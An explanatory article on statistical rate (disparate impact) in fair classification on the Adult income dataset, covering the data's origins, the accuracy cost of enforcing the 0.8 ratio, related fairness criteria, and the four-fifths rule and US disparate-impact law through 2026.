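# Statistical rate (disparate impact) on the Adult income dataset: what enforcing it costs in accuracy

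## The Adult dataset and the prediction task

Statistical rate measures how evenly a program that sorts people into two classes selects from different groups. It is calculated from the share of each group placed in the favourable class, by dividing the lowest share by the highest. A value of 1 means equal shares, and a common requirement is at least 0.8. Programs trained only to predict well can fall far below that, and enforcing this minimum usually lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the data. Researchers have most often studied this loss on Adult, a file of American survey records from 1994. The task is to predict who had an income above $50,000 a year, and the usual comparison is between men and women.

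### Where the records come from

Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi, then at Silicon Graphics, donated Adult in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets for testing learning algorithms. The repository's entry, *Adult* (1996), gives the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several Census Bureau products. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced it to the annual income supplement of the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate official US unemployment figures. The documentation of a related dataset suggested this source, and they checked it column by column, accepting a survey variable only if every row of Adult had an exact counterpart in the survey. Thirteen of the 15 columns matched exactly.

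Census interviewers collected the answers in March 1994, in person or by phone, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a review of the data used in fairness research. Becker kept only people over 16 who worked at least one hour a week and had an income above $100. These filters were meant to remove noisy records, but they also excluded adults who lacked either work or income.

That left 48,842 records, one per person. Each has 14 attributes: age, type of employer, education (once in words and once as a number), marital status, occupation, relationship within the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours, country of origin, and a survey weight. Census statisticians used the weight to estimate figures for the whole population from the sample. Fairness researchers commonly discard it, so the percentages below describe the records in the file, not American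 workers in 1994 as a whole.

A fifteenth column holds the label, the yes/no answer that a program has to predict. It records whether the person's income was above $50,000, a high threshold when the median US income was $26,000. Income here means adjusted gross income, a tax concept. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) report in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* that a larger related dataset uses total personal income instead, and that its makers warned that the two labels may behave differently.

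Le Quy and colleagues count 3,620 records (7.4% of the file) with missing values, mostly for occupation and type of employer. Many researchers delete these records and work with the remaining 45,222, while others keep them or do not explain what they did. The choice slightly affects every figure that follows because, by subtraction, only about 13% of the incomplete records are above the income line, compared with 24% of the whole file.

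### Men and women in the data

Most studies form the groups using the "sex" column, which has two values, Female and Male. Respondents reported their own sex within those two categories. Many papers call the column "gender". About two thirds of the records are for men.

*Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) reports that 30% of men and 11% of women are above the income threshold. *FAHT* (2019) puts the difference between the two shares at 19.45 percentage points, and *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) puts the ratio of the women's share to the men's at 0.3597. Together, these two figures imply shares of 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women, which match the 2023 paper's after rounding. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) gives the counts for the dataset with incomplete records removed, and the ratio calculated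 from them is almost the same.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file: records | 32,650 | 16,192 | 48,842 |
| Full file: share above $50,000 | 30.4% | 10.9% | 23.9% |
| Complete records only | 30,527 | 14,695 | 45,222 |
| Of these, above $50,000 | 9,539 | 1,669 | 11,208 |
| Share above $50,000 | 31.2% | 11.4% | 24.8% |

The ratio in the labels is therefore about 0.36, whichever version of the file one uses. Besse and colleagues computed a 95% confidence interval of 0.343 to 0.377, so sampling error cannot explain the disparity.

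A program that predicted every label correctly would have a statistical rate of 0.36, less than half of the usual target of 0.8, so any program that reaches 0.8 on these records must get some of them wrong.

### Classifier, score and accuracy

A classifier is a rule that takes a person's attributes and returns one of two predictions. On Adult, the positive prediction is that the person's income is above $50,000. Most classifiers first compute a score, often an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the person's income is above $50,000, and then compare it with a cut-off, typically 0.5. Someone with a score of 0.62 gets a positive prediction at a cut-off of 0.5 and a negative one at 0.7, so moving the cut-off changes how many people get a positive prediction even if nothing else about the classifier changes.

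Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in common use on Adult, multiplies each of a person's attributes by a numerical weight, adds up the results to a total t, and converts the total into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). A total of zero gives a score of 0.5, a large positive total gives a score near 1, and a large negative total gives a score near 0. The decision boundary is the set of attribute combinations whose score equals the cut-off, and it separates predicted high earners from everyone else.

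A training algorithm takes records with known labels and searches for the weights that minimise the loss, which grows when the classifier assigns a low probability to the true label. The loss changes smoothly, so it serves as a substitute for the number of mistakes, which is awkward to minimise directly because it jumps whenever a record crosses the boundary.

Accuracy is the share of records that the classifier labels correctly, and prediction error is the share it labels incorrectly. Researchers measure both on a test set, which is data kept out of training, because a flexible classifier can do very well on the records it was fitted to and worse on new ones. Adult comes with a random split of 32,561 training records and 16,281 test records, or 30,162 and 15,060 after incomplete records are removed. Zafar and colleagues instead averaged their results over five random 70%/30% splits. Besse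 and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set for a classifier trained on the other nine tenths.

These habits limit how finely one can compare results across papers. On a test set of about 15,000 people, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of just over half a percentage point either way from chance alone. A 0.3-point difference between two papers that used different splits is therefore very weak evidence that one classifier is more accurate. The same difference is better evidence when both classifiers are tested on the same people, since neither gets an easier set of cases.

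The ratio between groups is noisier than the accuracy because it depends on a small number of high-earning women. Among the complete records, 1,669 women earn more than $50,000, and a one-third test set contains about 550 of them. Besse and colleagues' confidence interval is roughly 0.017 on each side for the full file, and would be nearer 0.03 for a third of it.

### The accuracy of predicting "no" for everyone

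A classifier that ignores all 14 attributes and predicts "not over $50,000" for every person is correct on 34,014 of the 45,222 complete records, an accuracy of 75.2%. On the full file, its accuracy is 76.1%.

A rule based on one well-chosen attribute is about 80% accurate, and Ding and colleagues report 85% for a standard logistic regression. The logistic regression is therefore about ten percentage points more accurate than predicting the same income class for everyone, and this gain is the right scale for judging how much accuracy a fairness requirement loses. A fall from 85% to 83% removes a fifth of the gain. In a test set of 15,060 people, each percentage point is about 150 people.

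A classifier that always predicts the lower income class selects no men and no women, so its statistical rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. But a classifier that selected the same tiny share of each group would have a rate of 1 and an accuracy very close to 75%. A sensible method of enforcing the statistical rate on Adult should therefore not fall much below that accuracy, however strict the target.

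The baseline of always predicting "no" is right for 88.6% of the women in the complete records and only 68.8% of the men. Ding and colleagues' logistic regression was more accurate for women (92.7%) than overall (85%), although classifiers often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. The high accuracy for women mostly reflects how few of them earn above the income threshold. Those results imply an accuracy of roughly 81% for men, so the classifier improved on the baseline by about 12 points for men and only about 4 for women.

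The same imbalance affects whom an ordinary classifier selects. Besse and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a decision tree, gradient boosting and a neural network on Adult. All four identified people below the income threshold much more reliably than people above it. This tendency was stronger for women, so the ratio between women and men was lower in all four sets of predictions than the 0.36 in the labels. Removing the sex column barely changed the ratio or the accuracy. That is not very surprising, because the relationship column, for instance, includes the values "Husband" and "Wife".

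### Minimising error subject to a constraint

Since ordinary training leaves the ratio so low, anyone who wants a higher one has to ask for it. The usual way is constrained optimisation. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, state the problem in a form that covers statistical rate along with many other measures. For statistical rate alone it reads:

minimise Pr[f ≠ Y] subject to (lowest selection rate) / (highest selection rate) ≥ τ

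Here f is the classifier's prediction, Y is the true label, and Pr[f ≠ Y] is the prediction error, the probability that they differ. A group's selection rate is the share of its members with a positive prediction. The target ratio is τ (tau), for instance 0.8.

One can picture the procedure as removing every classifier whose ratio is below τ from a list of all available classifiers, then picking the most accurate one left. That classifier can't be more accurate than the best one on the full list, and the difference between the two is the accuracy lost to the constraint. The loss is zero if the best classifier on the full list already meets the target. Raising τ may remove more classifiers, so the loss either stays the same or grows.

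This reasoning holds exactly only if the training algorithm finds the most accurate classifier allowed and accuracy is measured on the training data. In practice, algorithms search imperfectly and the reported accuracy comes from the test set, so a constrained classifier can be slightly more accurate than an unconstrained one without contradicting the reasoning.

Zafar and colleagues also solve the reverse problem, making the groups as equal as possible while letting the loss rise by no more than a fixed percentage. Another variant replaces the hard limit with a penalty for inequality, which is added to the error and multiplied by a number that sets how much inequality matters. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for predictions that are numbers instead of yes/no answers. It considers only two groups, which is common in this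 literature and unavoidable in nearly all work on Adult that uses the sex column.

### How Adult became the standard test

The earliest fairness paper on Adult that Ding and colleagues found is a 2009 paper by Calders and co-authors, who chose the dataset partly because it contains attributes such as sex and race. A 2013 paper by Zemel and co-authors made it popular. By 2021, more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used it, and two widely used software packages, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, included it as a standard example. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* covers only fairness articles from selected conferences and workshops between 2014 and mid-2021. Adult appears in 118 of these 558 articles, more than any other dataset. COMPAS, a set of criminal-risk records from Florida, is second with 81.

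Researchers test fairness methods on Adult partly because the data suit the purpose. They describe real people and include protected attributes, and the groups differ sharply in how often the label is positive, so there is a disparity for a method to reduce. Once well-known papers had reported results on Adult, anyone with a new method also had a reason to use it, if only to allow a comparison.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls the prediction task "contrived", which seems fair, since nobody gets a job or loses a loan because a classifier places them above $50,000. Besse and colleagues defend the dataset as a realistic stand-in for credit scoring, because a bank would use much the same techniques to judge its customers. When a paper reports that a method "selects" more women, it means that the method predicts a high income for more of them, including some who did not have one. In lending,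 a mistake of that kind could end in a default, and the opposite mistake would turn away a customer who could have repaid. On Adult, each counts as one wrong record. Whether the labels are a fair standard is a separate dispute.

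## What statistical rate measures and what it leaves out

Calculating statistical rate requires only the classifier's predictions and each person's group, not the true labels. An employer or outside auditor can therefore calculate it without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. The absence of true labels also explains most of the odd results below, including the perfect score for predictions made by coin toss.

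### The definition

If Pr[f = 1 | g] is the selection rate of group g under classifier f, then

statistical rate of f = (lowest Pr[f = 1 | g] of any group) / (highest Pr[f = 1 | g] of any group)

A classifier that predicts a high income for 20% of men and 8% of women has a statistical rate of 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4. The statistical rate always divides the smaller proportion by the larger, so it cannot exceed 1 and does not show which group had the lower proportion. With more than two groups, only the lowest and highest proportions affect it.

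The formula comes from Celis and colleagues, but they use "statistical rate" for each group's selection rate and give the ratio its own symbol. Later work, such as *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), uses the term for a single score for the whole classifier. A target such as 0.8 refers to this score.

### Other names for the ratio

Most papers use a different name for statistical rate. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, introduced "disparate impact" to computer science as the name of a ratio, which they abbreviate as DI. The term comes from law, where it covers much more than a ratio. Under the paper's definition, data show disparate impact if the minority's selection rate is at most 0.8 times the majority's, a cut-off taken from US employment guidelines.

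DI detects disparity in only one direction. If a classifier selects women twice as often as men, its DI is 2 and it passes, while its statistical rate is 0.5. For attributes with several values, Feldman and colleagues compare each group with one default group. If three groups have selection rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and the group at 30% is the default, the two DI values are 0.67 and 1.33, and the statistical rate is 0.5.

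Zafar and colleagues use the term "p%-rule", which they credit to a 2005 work by Biddle. They calculate the ratio both ways, women to men and men to women, and require the smaller one to be at least p/100. For two groups, their 80%-rule is equivalent to a statistical rate of at least 0.8. In *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, Žliobaitė (2015) lists the one-way version as the "impact ratio" and gives an older name, *slift*, from a 2009 paper by Pedreschi and co-authors.

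A reader comparing papers therefore has to check which group's rate is divided by which. In *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), the ratio can take any value from zero upwards, and the experiments discard scenarios in which it exceeds 5. The reader also has to check what a positive prediction means. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) covers lending data where a positive prediction means a default, so a ratio above 1 is the bad direction. On Adult, the versions usually agree because ordinary classifiers select women less often than men. They differ only if a correction overshoots and the classifier selects women more often.

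### The ratio and the parity gap

The parity gap measures the same disparity as the highest selection rate minus the lowest, so it is 0 when the rates are equal. Researchers call this condition statistical parity or demographic parity, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) also lists the names "equal acceptance rate" and "benchmarking".

When two groups' selection rates are unequal, the ratio and the difference between them can give very different impressions of the disparity. Rates of 2% and 4% have the same ratio as rates of 40% and 80%, but the first pair differs by 2 percentage points and the second by 40. Among 1,000 women, the shortfall is 20 people in the first case and 400 in the second.

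A high statistical rate guarantees a small gap in selection rates. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the lowest rate is at least τ times the highest, the gap between them is at most 1 − τ. That is because the gap is at most (1 − τ) times the highest rate, which cannot exceed 1. The converse is false, since a classifier that selects 1% of men and no women has a gap of one percentage point but a statistical rate of zero.

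Žliobaitė argues against ratios altogether. Žliobaitė tested the measures on artificial populations of 10,000 people with a known amount of discrimination and averaged the results over 100 runs. When only 10% of people got the positive outcome and the protected group made up 90% of the population, the ratios indicated severe discrimination in data that contained almost none. When 90% of people got the positive outcome and the protected group again made up 90% of the population, the plain difference was near zero even though discrimination was close to its maximum.

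The survey's preferred measure divides the gap by the largest gap possible at the same overall selection rate. If every income above $50,000 in Adult's labels belonged to a man, 35.8% of men and no women would be above that threshold, a gap of 35.8 points. The actual gap of 19.45 points is 54% of that maximum.

These results are a good reason to distrust a ratio of very low rates, because a few people can change it substantially. If 4% of men are selected, selecting 30 of 1,000 women instead of 20 raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.75. But the ratio also captures relative differences that the gap misses. A woman with a 2% chance of selection is half as likely to be selected as a man with a 4% chance, even though the gap is only two percentage points.

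### Some hard cases

The table applies the formula to six sets of predictions. Its last column gives the same ratio for rejection rates, again dividing the smaller rate by the larger.

| Predictions | Men selected | Women selected | Statistical rate | Parity gap (points) | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Adult label correct | 30.4% | 10.9% | 0.36 | 19.5 | 0.78 |
| A fair coin toss for each person | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
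| Nobody selected | 0% | 0% | 0/0, undefined | 0 | 1 |
| One man selected, no women | 0.003% | 0% | 0 | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| Low rates | 4% | 2% | 0.50 | 2 | 0.98 |
| High rates | 80% | 40% | 0.50 | 40 | 0.33 |

The first row is the most common complaint about the measure. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity rules out the ideal predictor, one that always matches the true outcome, whenever that outcome is correlated with the group. They argue that such a predictor can hardly count as discriminatory. Their objection assumes that the labels are sound. Zafar and colleagues accept it when one can tell whether past decisions were right, but recommend the ratio when the historical decisions in the training data were biased.

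A coin toss passes as fair because its errors fall equally on both groups. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that a random classifier is maximally fair under a broad class of fairness measures. This is not a serious problem in itself, since measuring accuracy reveals that the classifier is useless. It is more troubling that a classifier can also pass when it is much less accurate for one group than for the other. Hardt and colleagues say this can arise naturally when there is little training data on the less accurately classified group.

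A classifier can score well on both statistical rate and accuracy while choosing among women at random. Suppose that, in Adult's complete records, a classifier selects exactly the 9,539 high-earning men, and then selects the same share of women, 31.2%, by lottery. It picks about 4,590 women, of whom only about 520 have high incomes. Its statistical rate is 1. Its accuracy is 88%, better than the 85% of an ordinary logistic regression, because men make up two thirds of the records and most of the women it rejects do not have high incomes.

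*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) includes in its catalogue of abuses a case where a firm might deliberately do business with the "wrong" members of a protected group, then cite their poor results as grounds for avoiding the group in future.

The two rows with almost no selections show that the ratio is unstable when very few people are selected. A single positive prediction for a man takes it from undefined to zero, the worst possible score, while the parity gap hardly changes and the predictions for the other 48,841 people stay the same. A classifier with a very high decision cut-off can come close to this situation.

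Statistical rate depends heavily on which outcome counts as positive, as the rejection column shows. Selection rates of 4% and 2% give a ratio of 0.5, well below a 0.8 target, but the corresponding rejection rates of 96% and 98% give 0.98. On Adult, the labels have a statistical rate of 0.36 under the standard coding, but would have a rate of 0.78, just short of the usual target, if low income were the positive class. Older work calculated ratios from refusals. In *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013), *slift* compares rates of credit denial, and values above 1 are the warning sign.

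For two groups, the selection ratio is lower than the corresponding ratio of rejection rates whenever the selection rates add up to less than 100%, as they do for the Adult labels. As a general safeguard, Menon and Williamson suggest scoring both a classifier and its "anti-classifier", which reverses every prediction, and keeping the lower score.

### Criteria that use the true label

Other fairness criteria compare how often the classifier is right or wrong about each group. The true positive rate is the share of people above the income line whom the classifier selects, and the false positive rate is the share of people below the line whom it selects. The false discovery rate is the share of selected people who are below the line. Hardt and colleagues call equal true positive rates "equal opportunity", and use "equalized odds" when the false positive rates match as well. A perfect predictor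 meets all these conditions, but a useless classifier that selects no one also satisfies equalized odds.

In their 2020 paper, Celis and colleagues suggest statistical rate for disparities in loan approval, and the false positive rate for criminal risk scores, where the harm is wrongly labelling a defendant as high-risk. They suggest the false discovery rate for medicine when treatment is costly and some patients who receive it do not need it.

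Improving one of these measures can worsen another. In their 2018 experiments on Adult, Celis and colleagues divided the lower rate by the higher for each criterion, so 1 means the rates for men and women are equal. They compared an unconstrained classifier with versions that reached a statistical rate of at least 0.8.

| Rate compared between men and women | Unconstrained | Statistical rate enforced |
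|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| True positive rate | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| False discovery rate | 0.84 | 0.46 |

The false positive rates moved closer together, but the false discovery rates moved far apart. At first, positive predictions were about equally reliable for both sexes. Afterwards, they were wrong more than twice as often for one sex as for the other. The less reliable predictions were almost certainly those for women, because only 11% of women have high incomes and the classifier had to select many more of them.

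Part of this conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Let b be a group's base rate, the share of its members whose true label is positive, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. A group's selected members are either above the line or below it, so

selection rate = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × b

Now suppose that men and women have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

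men's selection rate − women's selection rate = (TPR − FPR) × (men's b − women's b)

The selection rates are equal only if one of the factors on the right is zero. On Adult the base rates differ by 19.45 points, so TPR must equal FPR. The classifier then selects people above and below the income threshold equally often, and its predictions carry no information about income. An informative classifier can have equal selection rates and equal true positive rates across groups, but its false positive rates must then differ.

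With base rates of 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women, a classifier with equal error rates for both groups reaches a statistical rate of 0.8 only if its FPR is at least about 40% of its TPR. People below the income threshold outnumber those above it by more than three to one, so any such classifier that selects anyone produces more false positives than true positives. It is therefore less accurate than predicting "no" for everyone. On these labels, no classifier more accurate than this baseline can have both a statistical rate of at least 0.8 and equal error rates for men and women.

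### Unequal subgroups behind equal totals

Equal selection rates for men and women overall can hide unequal rates within smaller groups. Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 900 of each in community A and 100 of each in community B. A classifier selects 20% of the men in both communities. Among the women, it selects 198 from A (22%) and two from B (2%). It therefore selects 200 men and 200 women in total, which gives a statistical rate of 1 overall but only 0.1 within community B.

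Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, trained a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network on Adult, then adjusted their predictions to equalise selection between men and women overall. Among American Indians, the disparity between the sexes grew for all three models. The paper measured disparity as the covariance between sex and prediction within each racial group, which does not translate directly into a statistical rate.

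The paper's other numbers also look odd for Adult. Its random forest had an error rate of about 34%, while predicting "no" for everyone would have an error rate of only 24%. Women made up 47% of the people it selected, although they are about 15% of those who earn more than $50,000. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the effect can occur than of how large it is.

Alabdulmohsin then required equal selection of men and women within each racial group, which reduced the disparities with negligible further loss of accuracy. This remedy is limited because someone has to choose the groups in advance. Alabdulmohsin also proves that no classifier can be free of gender disparity in every possible subgroup unless it gives everyone the same prediction or the other attributes carry no information about gender.

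Conversely, the ratio can be low overall even when men and women are treated equally within every subgroup. If women apply more often to the more competitive of two university programmes, they will have a lower admission rate overall even when each programme admits men and women at the same rate. Žliobaitė therefore recommends comparing people with similar qualifications before calling a disparity discrimination. On Adult, one could compare men and women with the same education or weekly hours, but one would first have to decide which differences count as legitimate explanations.

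Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) note in *BiMi Sheets* that requiring equal treatment for every combination of sex and race is stricter than requiring it for sex and race separately, but that some combinations may include too few people to measure. For example, if a subgroup of 100 women has five positive predictions and the selection rate for men is 20%, one more positive prediction in the subgroup raises the statistical rate from 0.25 to 0.30.

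## The four-fifths rule and disparate impact in law

The usual target of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. The EEOC enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The Guidelines apply to everything employers use to choose people, from written tests to interviews, and describe how an employer can justify a procedure that selects some groups less often than others. The agencies use the four-fifths rule to help decide which disparities to investigate, but it does not settle whether an employer has broken the law.

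### The wording of the rule

The rule is in section 1607.4(D) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The agencies divide each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. They will generally treat a result below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and a result above four-fifths generally will not count as such evidence. Adverse impact means a substantially different selection rate that puts a race, sex or ethnic group at a disadvantage. Because the comparison is always with the highest rate, the rule can protect men as well as women, and with two groups the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one is the same as the statistical rate.

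In an example from the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three rates are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 times the first, and only 0.75 indicates adverse impact. A ratio of exactly 0.8 therefore passes, although it would fail under Feldman and colleagues' definition. The agencies compare men with women, and racial groups with one another, but do not require employers to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men.

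The rest of section 1607.4(D) qualifies the rule. A smaller difference may still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive produced an unusual pool of applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period or results of the same procedure elsewhere.

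### Small numbers and large ones

Suppose an employer selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.75, which is below four-fifths. But if the employer had chosen seven of the 20 at random, women would have got three places or fewer exactly half the time. The employer could not have passed anyway, because the most even split of seven places is four and three. Under the agencies' guidance, enforcement is generally inappropriate when choosing one different person would give the other group the higher rate, as choosing one more woman in place of a man would here.

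Now suppose the employer selects 4,100 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men. The ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the employer had chosen the 9,100 people at random, the two selection rates would have been within 1.4 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. The actual gap of nine points is almost 13 times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Because the employer selected 900 fewer women than men, the agencies could well regard the gap as practically significant too.

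The Guidelines set no number for practical significance, but the agencies give the example of a hypothetical employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record. This policy disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide, so the selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. In effect, they use the ratio of rejection rates instead of the ratio of selection rates.

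Despite these problems, the agencies prefer the four-fifths rule to significance tests because such tests often miss large differences in small samples. If an employer selects 10 of 20 men and 5 of 20 women, the women's rate is half the men's, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The agencies wanted something easy to calculate that would draw attention to serious disparities, and they call the four-fifths comparison a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition".

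The four-fifths rule is a crude test. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early statistical study, found that in many situations the rule leads to large errors, both indicating a disparity where every group had the same chance and missing real disparities. For example, if a lottery gives each of 50 men and 50 women a 30% chance of selection, the lower selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher about 45% of the time.

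The Adult test set is large enough that false alarms of this kind are not a major concern when comparing all men with all women. A misleading pass is more likely. Suppose a classifier selects 20% of the roughly 10,170 men in the standard test set of complete records and 16% of the 4,890 women, which just meets the 0.8 target. The four-point gap is about six times its standard error, so an employer with those figures would pass the four-fifths comparison but could still face a finding of adverse impact.

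### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Disparate impact entered American law through the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII prohibited them even without intent to discriminate. Congress wrote disparate impact liability into Title VII in 1991.

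In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that gives legal advice to the executive branch, sets out how a claim now proceeds:

1. The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
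3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The ratio of selection rates is relevant only to the first step, and it is not enough even there, because the plaintiff must also show what caused the disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were not white while most of the other staff were. The Supreme Court ruled that these statistics were insufficient unless the workers also identified the specific practice that produced them. That practice is easy to identify if a classifier makes the whole hiring decision, but if the classifier is one stage among several, the plaintiff needs the selection rates for that stage.

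Two employers could therefore use tests with the same ratio of 0.5 and get opposite results in court. The first wins because it shows that people with high scores do the job better, and nobody can suggest an equally good test with a smaller disparity. The second loses because it has no evidence connecting its test to the job.

The accuracy lost by enforcing a statistical rate would matter mostly at the third step. Someone suing over a hiring classifier could propose a version with a higher ratio as the alternative, and the employer could reply that it predicts less well. How large a loss the law tolerates is disputed. Under the Guidelines, an employer choosing between procedures that are "substantially equally valid" should use the one with less adverse impact, which seems to allow a slightly weaker one. The Office of Legal Counsel requires an alternative that serves the employer's aims "just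 as well", with no extra cost or burden. On its reading, even a drop of one percentage point might defeat the claim. Results on Adult cannot settle such a case, because they measure how well a classifier predicts income, and a court would want to know how well it predicts performance in a particular job.

### Machine learning's version of the rule

Watkins and co-authors object that machine learning researchers, who often call the ratio itself "disparate impact", have mistaken the rule for the law. They call this "epistemic trespassing", in which experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack expertise. They argue that fairness software spread the mistake by labelling the ratio "disparate impact", and that the danger is greatest where the law regulates the decision. For example, a developer might conclude that a hiring tool is lawful because its "disparate impact" is 0.82,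 or that it is unlawful at 0.7 and correct it in a way that creates a new legal problem.

They are right about the law. The ratio contains no information about causes, business necessity or alternatives, and Title VII itself specifies no ratio.

Researchers still have a reasonable case for keeping 0.8 as a convention. Accuracy losses are comparable across papers only if the classifiers have to meet the same requirement, and 0.8 is the one most readers will recognise. A significance test would be a poor replacement because its threshold depends on the sample size. If a classifier selects 20% of men in the Adult test set, a ratio below about 0.93 is statistically significant, but in a test set a tenth of the size, the ratio would have to be below about 0.79. The choice of 0.8 is still arbitrary, and reaching it does not mean that a classifier has met a legal standard.

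### Using gender to reach the target

Title VII also prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of sex or another protected characteristic. Some ways of raising the statistical rate do this. If a classifier uses a cut-off of 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women, a woman with a score of 0.4 gets a positive prediction and a man with the same score does not. If the prediction decided who got a job, the man could argue that he lost it because of his sex. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for men and women on employment-related tests, or adjusting the scores by sex.

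*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the leading case on the conflict between disparate treatment and disparate impact. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave an exam for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would have lost such a claim. A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to sex in *United States v. Brennan* (2011).

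A low ratio alone would probably not meet that standard. In New Haven the racial disparity was plain, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good alternative. An employer that changes its decisions just to move a ratio from 0.7 to 0.8 has evidence for only part of the first step.

A group-blind classifier applies the same rule to everyone, usually with a larger loss of accuracy. It is legally safer, but not entirely safe, because its designer may have used people's sex during training to choose that rule. The *Ricci* majority wrote that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity, which appears to leave room for training with a fairness constraint. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view of race, treating even a neutral-looking step as intentional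 discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Courts that applied that principle to sex could object to the fairness constraint itself, even if the finished classifier doesn't use the sex column.

The EEOC voted on 29 June 2026 to rescind guidelines from 1979 that allowed employers to respond to adverse impact with voluntary affirmative action, including goals that took sex into account. Employers that followed the guidelines could cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence, but according to DirectEmployers (2026) this defence is not available for anything employers do after the rescission. In *NWLC Reacts to EEOC Rescinding Decades-Old Affirmative Action Guidelines*, the National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the vote does not overrule Supreme Court decisions allowing some affirmative action. The Center expects the change to confuse employers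 and deter them from lawful steps.

### The federal retreat in 2025 and 2026

Federal policy has moved quickly away from disparate impact since the first half of this decade. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how employers might assess adverse impact in hiring tools that use artificial intelligence, but the agency has since removed it from its website.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejects disparate impact liability on the ground that such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact liability from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money (National Law Review, *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations*, 2025).

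In an employment opinion dated 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group. In its view, if differences in outcome can make an employer liable, and proving that a practice is job-related is expensive, the cheapest protection is to equalize outcomes by making decisions based on race. It reasons that because the Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, the government may not push employers to do so either.

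Much of the argument is based on the burden of proof that the Guidelines impose. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact is supposed to carry out a validation study to show that the procedure measures or predicts something important to the job. Such a study requires between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on its type, according to the opinion. The Office would instead presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose.

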